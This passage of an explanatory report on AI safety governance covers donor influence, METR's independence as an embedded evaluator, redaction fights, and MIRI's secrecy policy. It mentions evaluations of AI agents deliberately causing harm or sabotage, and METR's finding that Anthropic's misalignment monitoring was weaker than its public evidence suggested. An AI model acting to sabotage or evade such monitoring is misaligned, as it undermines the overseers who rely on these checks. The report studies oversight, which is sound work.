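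A better answer to the charge that a few donors took over the subject is that other funders neglected it. American federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, so organisations went to donors who would fund it. The first donors to a neglected field will dominate it at first, whatever their intentions, and the obvious remedy is for others to contribute. Outsiders can at least see what Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support from their grant lists, while many company research budgets are much less visible.

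A donor can change what the public hears without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that a hundred researchers are equally divided about whether advanced AI threatens human survival, and a donor pays 20 of those who think it does to work on the question full-time. Nobody's beliefs have changed, but journalists and officials will now hear much more from one side. Funders can have this kind of influence even when every researcher is sincere, and it is probably the most important kind that AI safety's funders have had. Philanthropy has the same effect in every field. Three foundations, including the Omidyar Network, helped to pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, which is critical of the AI companies. That funding is no reason to think that the researchers would otherwise have reached a different conclusion, but it may have given them the time to do the study.

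## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they examine?

An outside evaluator is an organisation outside a company that examines its models or safety practices. Governments and the public need such evaluators because most of what they know about unreleased models comes from the firms that build them. But an evaluator adds little if the company can steer it, even without asking anyone to lie. The company may pay the evaluator, or staff at the two organisations may be friends and former colleagues. The company can also decide what the evaluator is allowed to see, study and publish. An evaluator may be independent in only some of these respects.

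METR is a natural test case because it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has published many of the terms of that work. It takes no money from any of them, yet as recently as October 2026 it published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto.

### METR's staff and their ties to the companies

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for dangerous AI. She was also one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company. METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate charity in December 2023. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

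METR has disclosed closer ties. Some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised METR's candour but thought the wording too mild. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges suspected that, by that standard, METR would have to stop judging Anthropic altogether.

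Accountancy can have a strict rule because there are many accountants. Evaluating a frontier model takes people who understand how companies train one, and many of those people have worked at a frontier AI company or could easily get a job at one. METR says it competes directly with the companies for staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even after its recent fundraising. This competition gives a researcher who may want a job at Anthropic next year a reason not to offend it, and a rule about friendships would not remove that incentive.

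METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Disclosure helps, but readers still have to guess how much a friendship, for example, affected a finding.

### METR's money

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. The initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, METR's joint project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

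In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The news site Protos, in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, "annualized" this to $142 million and called it a large budget. That is a mistake, because doubling the figure assumes that METR will raise as much again in the next six months, and calling it a budget assumes that METR will spend the money within a year. Donors often pay commitments over several years, and a charity that has just raised a lot of money may not need to raise more soon. METR's *November 2025 progress report* said that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, so $142 million would fund about 28 of them at that level.

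The companies give METR free tokens, the units by which they meter and charge for use of their models. METR uses these tokens for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would also hinder work unrelated to that company. METR could probably buy much of this usage with its new money, but not access to unreleased models, which companies do not sell.

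METR bans donations from employees of the companies it examines. It was previously open to such gifts, provided that they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Its published donor list partly supports this, since several donors have no special connection with AI safety. But the list gives no amounts, so readers cannot calculate from it how concentrated METR's funding is, although they can for Epoch AI.

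### The allegation of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give "employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside the company. He named METR as an example. Two days later the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted on X that METR could not be independent because it depended on the value of Anthropic's shares, and called on Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly 5 million views within days.

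Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because of where its funders get their money. Bass wrote that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that these shares had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of its portfolio. Bass also wrote that Good Ventures pays for most of the AI safety field, including organisations that fund METR. Bass reasoned that many of those organisations would fail if Anthropic did, so METR could not risk harming the company. Bass added that the same donors pay for journalism about the dangers of AI, which creates demand for evaluators.

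Moskovitz does not dispute that the shares exist. He replied that they "are entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that they had not gone to Coefficient itself. Their value is less certain. According to Protos, Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. The shares could therefore have been worth at most

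0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

Bass presented this maximum as a minimum. The Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax return lists $10.1 billion in assets and groups private investments into general categories, without naming Anthropic. If the $10.1 billion excludes the shares, they made up at most 43% of the combined total in May. Anthropic's value has since risen by more than half, so they may now make up more than half of it.

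There is much less evidence linking Good Ventures to METR. METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, but the list is incomplete, and some of their money could reach METR through pooled funds. Coefficient also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still part of it. None of this establishes how much of METR's current income, if any, comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Even if much of it does, Good Ventures would still have billions of dollars in other assets after a collapse in Anthropic's shares, and donors such as Pew and Packard do not depend on Anthropic's survival.

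The claim about journalism is partly documented. Coefficient's records show two grants, totalling $3.7 million, to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The centre acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors do not control its reporting. A shared donor does not show that journalists and evaluators are working to a common plan.

METR says it does not accept money from companies, which contradicts the claim that it is on their payroll. Nothing in the documented part of the funding chain suggests that it has made an exception. METR does benefit from free tokens, but they are very different from a salary.

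The central accusation is that this money distorts METR's judgement. Bass argued that warnings about AI help Anthropic by making its models seem powerful and by encouraging regulation that favours it. Reassuring reviews would presumably help too, by protecting the share price. If so, neither alarming nor comforting findings could count as evidence of METR's independence. A better test is whether METR criticises Anthropic's competence or honesty, because such criticism is hard to use as advertising. METR criticised both that autumn in its reviews of Anthropic's risk report.

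The worry behind the exaggeration is still reasonable, because so many of the field's donors hold AI shares. METR could answer some of the doubts by publishing the size of each large gift.

### Access and the choice of questions

A company can refuse an evaluator access even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each of its evaluations as either a partnership or done with no company involvement. Those done with no company involvement include three on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release model weights for anyone to download. METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies.

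The early partnerships gave METR very little power. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 was covered by non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect whether the models were released, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

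By 2026 the companies were giving METR much more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed it to test internal models and review non-public evidence for a joint assessment of whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said that none had editorial control over the public version. METR showed them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

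METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of this exercise, openly describes the concessions METR made to keep the companies' goodwill. METR offered them a "silent exit option", which let a company drop out without publicity. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Most editors would cut such claims anyway, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss because regulators and customers would want to know which company is the least safe.

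METR also limits what its staff say informally. Under its confidentiality policy, they should base any comment about an AI company on public information and avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to having a particular capability. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something can reveal a secret. An evaluator that leaked would soon lose its access, so some policy like this is necessary. But it means the public will seldom hear a METR researcher's candid overall opinion of a company.

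Which questions get asked usually depends on the form of the review. If METR comments on a risk report written by Anthropic, Anthropic has already decided which risks to discuss and which evidence to present. METR can say the argument is weak, but it may not learn about a problem the report leaves out. Embedded evaluators should do better, because they can ask employees about whatever looks odd. This works only if employees can speak freely, and in mid-October 2026 METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

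### The fight over publication

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported evaluators' right to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". The following month Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

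The companies were afraid that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. To prevent this, they discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff are unlikely to speak freely to an evaluator in front of a colleague, and there may be too few qualified evaluators for each company to have its own.

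Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

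Neither reply contradicts much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve reports by new evaluators, who have the least standing to object. OpenAI's assurance depends on what it counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but facts about how a company trains and monitors a model may be both trade secrets and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

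A company can also influence a report without blocking it, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack together, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

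The two charities said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction were shaped by concern that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The concern was sensible, since having no investigation at all would be worse than having a tactful one, but it gave OpenAI influence over the wording without OpenAI having to ask for it. Readers can allow for marked redactions, but they cannot tell where the wording was softened.

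### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also described a system of three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* sets out:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
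|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, a biosecurity charity | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | None announced | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest | METR | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. In September, Anthropic described Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but a month later Faculty's terms were still at an early stage and more limited than METR's. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

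Even METR is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. METR must also keep the project separate internally, so its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

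Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions, only in what it calls narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) also reports Anthropic's four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

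These terms are a clear improvement on the veto, and the right to dispute a redaction gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse the categories. How much METR can publish will depend on how broad those categories are. Press accounts mention customers' data, privileged information and some details of architecture, which a reader would rarely need to judge a risk. But Anthropic has also said that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. If the categories cover everything that could help a competitor, they could cover most of the evidence about how fast the company is progressing.

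### What readers could see of METR's reviews

Redactions had mattered less in earlier reviews. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published version left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said none of it had affected the conclusions. In March 2026 METR read the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed all five redactions in it. Anthropic had justified four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR concluded that disclosing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

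Outside review of redactions is useful because readers who cannot see a passage can learn that an outsider has seen it and thinks it unimportant. But it does not help with evidence that a company leaves out of a report entirely. The Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed in May 2026 had no specific redactions to assess, yet it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how employees used the models, and published only summaries of them. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to exclude the underlying material.

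The October review had a similar limitation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, under terms agreed before the new tiers. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

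METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the report's internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So although METR's review had no redactions, its readers outside Anthropic could not examine the evidence for one of its most serious criticisms.

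On 5 November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October its staff examined data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and the company's internal forecasts, and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though they were very unsure of that number, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

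This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that they rested on redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. METR conceded in its statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

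The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can see some of the evidence for the doubling, since progress on a combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also reported no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Readers have much less evidence for this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A second opinion would have been most valuable here, because METR itself had little confidence in the conclusion and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

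Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

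The argument about a roadmap is serious, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it is unlikely to make people safer. But the same redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was two weeks away from selling shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular case. A second evaluator or a state institute could read the full version and report whether the redactions were necessary, much as METR did in March, without revealing anything to competitors.

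Anthropic did not use its rights to suppress criticism of itself. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. These statements, published in the month of Anthropic's stock market listing, are good evidence that METR can criticise the company, though nobody outside can know what it saw and chose not to mention.

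### Auditors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on its premises to spot dangers before they harm the public. Evaluators can also be compared with financial auditors. Companies choose and pay their auditors, who therefore have a financial reason to keep their clients happy. METR does better in this respect because it takes no fee.

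In most other respects METR's position is weaker than that of auditors or bank examiners. The law requires listed companies to have an audit, and it sets rules on auditors' independence that the client cannot relax. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, because they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it. According to Protos, the agreement announced in September lasts eight weeks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Anthropic admits that the parallel with banking is imperfect.

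Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* also disagreed about the number of staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He still thought the arrangement was better than nothing, and said the real test was whether Anthropic would add evaluators as its models became more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week and hoped other companies would copy it.

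Publication matters more for AI evaluators than for bank examiners. Bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential, which does limited harm because the regulator can act on them. METR's president, Chris Painter, describes it as accountable to the public, but METR cannot fine Anthropic or delay a model. It can only tell people what it found and hope that customers, investors or legislators respond. A redaction that would be harmless in a bank examiner's report can therefore take away most of METR's power.

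Evaluators have tried to set minimum conditions themselves. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September 2026 asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the first two demands. Retaliation is harder to prevent, because a company that dislikes a report can let the agreement expire and choose a less critical evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

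Late that month President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work, so the companies are left to decide who chooses the evaluators, how much the evaluators may see and who controls what gets published. A company could keep its promise by picking a single evaluator, giving it two days of access and retaining a veto over its report.

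## Why do some safety organisations keep research secret?

Frontier AI companies redact evaluators' reports partly to protect trade secrets. Some safety organisations with nothing to sell also withhold research because they think it could help someone build a dangerous AI system.

### The case for withholding

The main argument for secrecy is that publishing safety research could also advance AI capabilities. To make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intended, researchers need to understand how it learns and plans, and the same understanding may help someone build a more capable system. If capabilities then improve faster than safety methods, a safety paper could do more harm than good.

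Published safety research has probably already sped up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. They saw it as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used the technique to help turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew huge investment into AI. But the technique also made models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, so it is hard to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

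The argument also depends on the assumption that researchers cannot tell in advance which insights are dangerous. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this in 2018 with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety insight of that kind would be fine to share. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. An insight like that might take years to become dangerous, and its discoverer would probably not foresee how. Soares concluded that very long delays before publication might be necessary.

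He accepted that this matters less if advanced AI is close. An idea that needs ten years to affect capabilities makes little difference if someone builds a dangerous system by other means in five. The argument is also hard to reconcile with another of his reasons for secrecy, that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. Both can be true only if other people would eventually develop the ideas into something powerful, in which case they might also use them to improve safety.

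Another argument for secrecy is that an organisation can publish withheld research later but cannot make people forget a published paper, so waiting seems to keep both options open. Waiting can also cause permanent losses, however. Soares acknowledged that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone was to waste effort rediscovering it. A result can also be lost if the people who understand it leave before anyone writes it up.

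Soares also argued that secrecy helps researchers think. He and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose implications they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared soon. A secrecy policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only if they wanted to release it. The evidence for this is the researchers' impressions of their own work. Even if those impressions are accurate, they support keeping conversations private much more than keeping results private, since a mathematician can work alone for years and then publish.

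Soares compared MIRI's research to the journals of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could ignore the journals and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. But Soares also noted that Maxwell found those equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had worked under a policy like MIRI's, Maxwell might not have been able to read it without working at the same institute.

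### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined what would happen if AI developers promptly released their code and published their ideas freely. Openness could change how fast AI advances, how closely developers compete and how many people share control of the result. These changes could make it easier or harder to get very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

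Openness probably speeds up AI development, because researchers can reuse each other's work instead of repeating it. The effect is clearer when one laboratory chooses to be open than when a law forces every company to be, since companies might invest less in research that their rivals could copy. Whether faster progress is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to want advanced AI soon if it would greatly improve medicine. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about whether it arrives safely. Bostrom thought a little more openness would change the speed only modestly, and he gave this effect little weight.

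He was more worried about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system is ready. A company that is a year ahead can stop to do that work, but a company that is a month ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. And the more developers there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without the safeguards.

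Openness is attractive because it makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) also considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

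Bostrom replied that the outcome depends on what developers lack most. If they mainly lack computing power, sharing algorithms leaves control with those who can afford the most computers, such as governments and large corporations. If they mainly lack one final idea, openness gives small groups a better chance of finding it and taking control. Training today's frontier models is so expensive that computing power seems to be the tighter limit, so openness about algorithms alone would probably not spread control very widely. Bostrom also feared that if many independent groups held powerful technology and attack turned out to be easier than defence, any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Overall, he thought the political effects of openness would probably increase existential risk.

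Bostrom, however, judged that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much else. Developers get constant feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. This makes outside critics of safety work especially valuable. He and MIRI disagree about how often a safety technique can be published without helping people build more capable systems. MIRI worked on the foundations of intelligence, where safety and capability research are particularly hard to separate, while a test that detects whether a model is lying might be much easier to share.

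### The unilateralist's curse

A group that keeps a result secret may not be the only one that has it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when several well-meaning people can each release something harmful, it will come out too often, because the most optimistic of them in effect decides for everyone.

Suppose that ten groups have each discovered the same harmful result. They all want to publish only if it is safe, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

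1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A single group would have made the mistake only 5% of the time. If N groups each independently have a probability p of misjudging the result, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. No group in this example is selfish or unusually careless.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledged in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that real groups rarely judge independently. Groups may have read the same studies or trained with the same people. The table shows how shared mistakes change the example when each group's chance of error stays at 5%. In the middle row, half of that risk comes from a mistake that all ten groups make together, such as trusting the same flawed paper.

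| How the groups' mistakes are related | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes | Chance that most of them are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | about 3 in a million |
| Half the risk is shared | 25% | 2.5% |
| All the risk is shared | 5% | 5% |

Correlated judgement weakens the curse, because ten groups that think alike behave more like one group, but it also makes consultation less useful. A majority vote almost eliminates the danger if the groups judge independently, but achieves nothing if they all share the same blind spot. AI safety researchers who use the same forums and training programmes may well be closer to sharing a blind spot than to judging independently.

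By the same reasoning, requiring unanimous agreement before publication can create the opposite bias, towards too much silence. Suppose the result is harmless and useful, but any of the ten groups can veto its publication. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. The most pessimistic group then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

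They propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to discuss the decision with everyone else who could act, though this is difficult when the discussion would spread the dangerous information. Another is to demand stronger evidence. In one of their examples, the true value of an initiative and the error in each person's estimate both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, that person should go ahead if their estimate is above zero, but if four people could each act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. People can also defer to a vote or an institution. In the early 2000s, for instance, a group of scientific journals agreed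 to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons.

Historical examples count against this advice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars were once so deferential to authority that the curse usefully offset this. Neither side has counted the successes and failures. The case for this advice is strongest where a single release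 could do enormous and permanent harm, and much weaker for an ordinary research paper that readers can criticise and correct.

### MIRI's policy and what became of it

In November 2018, MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication promised a specific benefit for safety. A year earlier, MIRI had begun a new research programme to find ways to build AI on foundations that people could understand better than today's neural networks. Even before the policy, it had reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to publish its work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

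Besides the danger of advancing AI capabilities, Soares gave practical reasons for secrecy. He thought time was short and writing papers took researchers away from the problem. Many people who read MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had done the work, so he doubted that these readers would lose much. He still expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and raise money, and it would be less able to help researchers elsewhere. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because it had more money than before and no longer saw winning over the wider field as its job.

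MIRI's policy had exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI, arranged with MIRI for his research to remain public by default. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy also published mathematical work on how agents reason about the world. But MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step useful if only because it would provide data about the consequences.

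MIRI's results have been hard to interpret. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and some staff were leaving. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. In the comments on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet but said that it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

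Secrecy may not have caused the failure. Ambitious research often fails, and groups that publish freely have not solved alignment either. But outside experts might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or at least helped work out which of Soares's three explanations was right. Publishing failures also helps others avoid repeating them. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did not work.

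Secrecy probably harms newcomers more than established researchers. Soares invited outsiders who cared about the same problems to get in touch or apply for a job, an offer that is most useful to people who already have the right skills and contacts. Students usually learn a field by reading its latest work and trying to improve on it. When MIRI announced the policy, a reader planning a dissertation on how to limit what AI agents do said it would be frustrating to spend years duplicating insights that MIRI already had.

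Secrecy makes research hard for donors to judge, because a charity with valuable secrets looks the same from outside as one that has found nothing. If donors insist on seeing the work, they put pressure on researchers to reveal something dangerous, but if they don't, they may pay for years of failure. MIRI's large donors kept giving. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and the Fund then awarded it another $563,000. These donors may have learned enough in private to judge the research, or simply trusted the researchers.

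Smaller donors usually have no such access. One commenter on the 2025 fundraiser asked MIRI for a list of recent projects with their costs. For the dangerous ones, the commenter asked for at least the hours spent and whether the work was continuing, which would reveal little about the content. The employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. MIRI accepted that some donors would prefer to give elsewhere. The answer is honest, but it suggests that an organisation used to secrecy about dangerous ideas can also get used to explaining less about the rest of its work.

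In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication had become its top priorities, ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The release of ChatGPT had also made officials and the public much more willing to discuss extinction, so MIRI saw a better chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. At least one staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength and that technical evidence would do more to persuade governments and companies.

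The change also made MIRI's secrecy harder to defend, because MIRI was now asking governments to stop other people's research. MIRI has explained its arguments publicly and at length, but outsiders cannot examine the failed research programme that contributed to its pessimism.

### Conjecture's three levels

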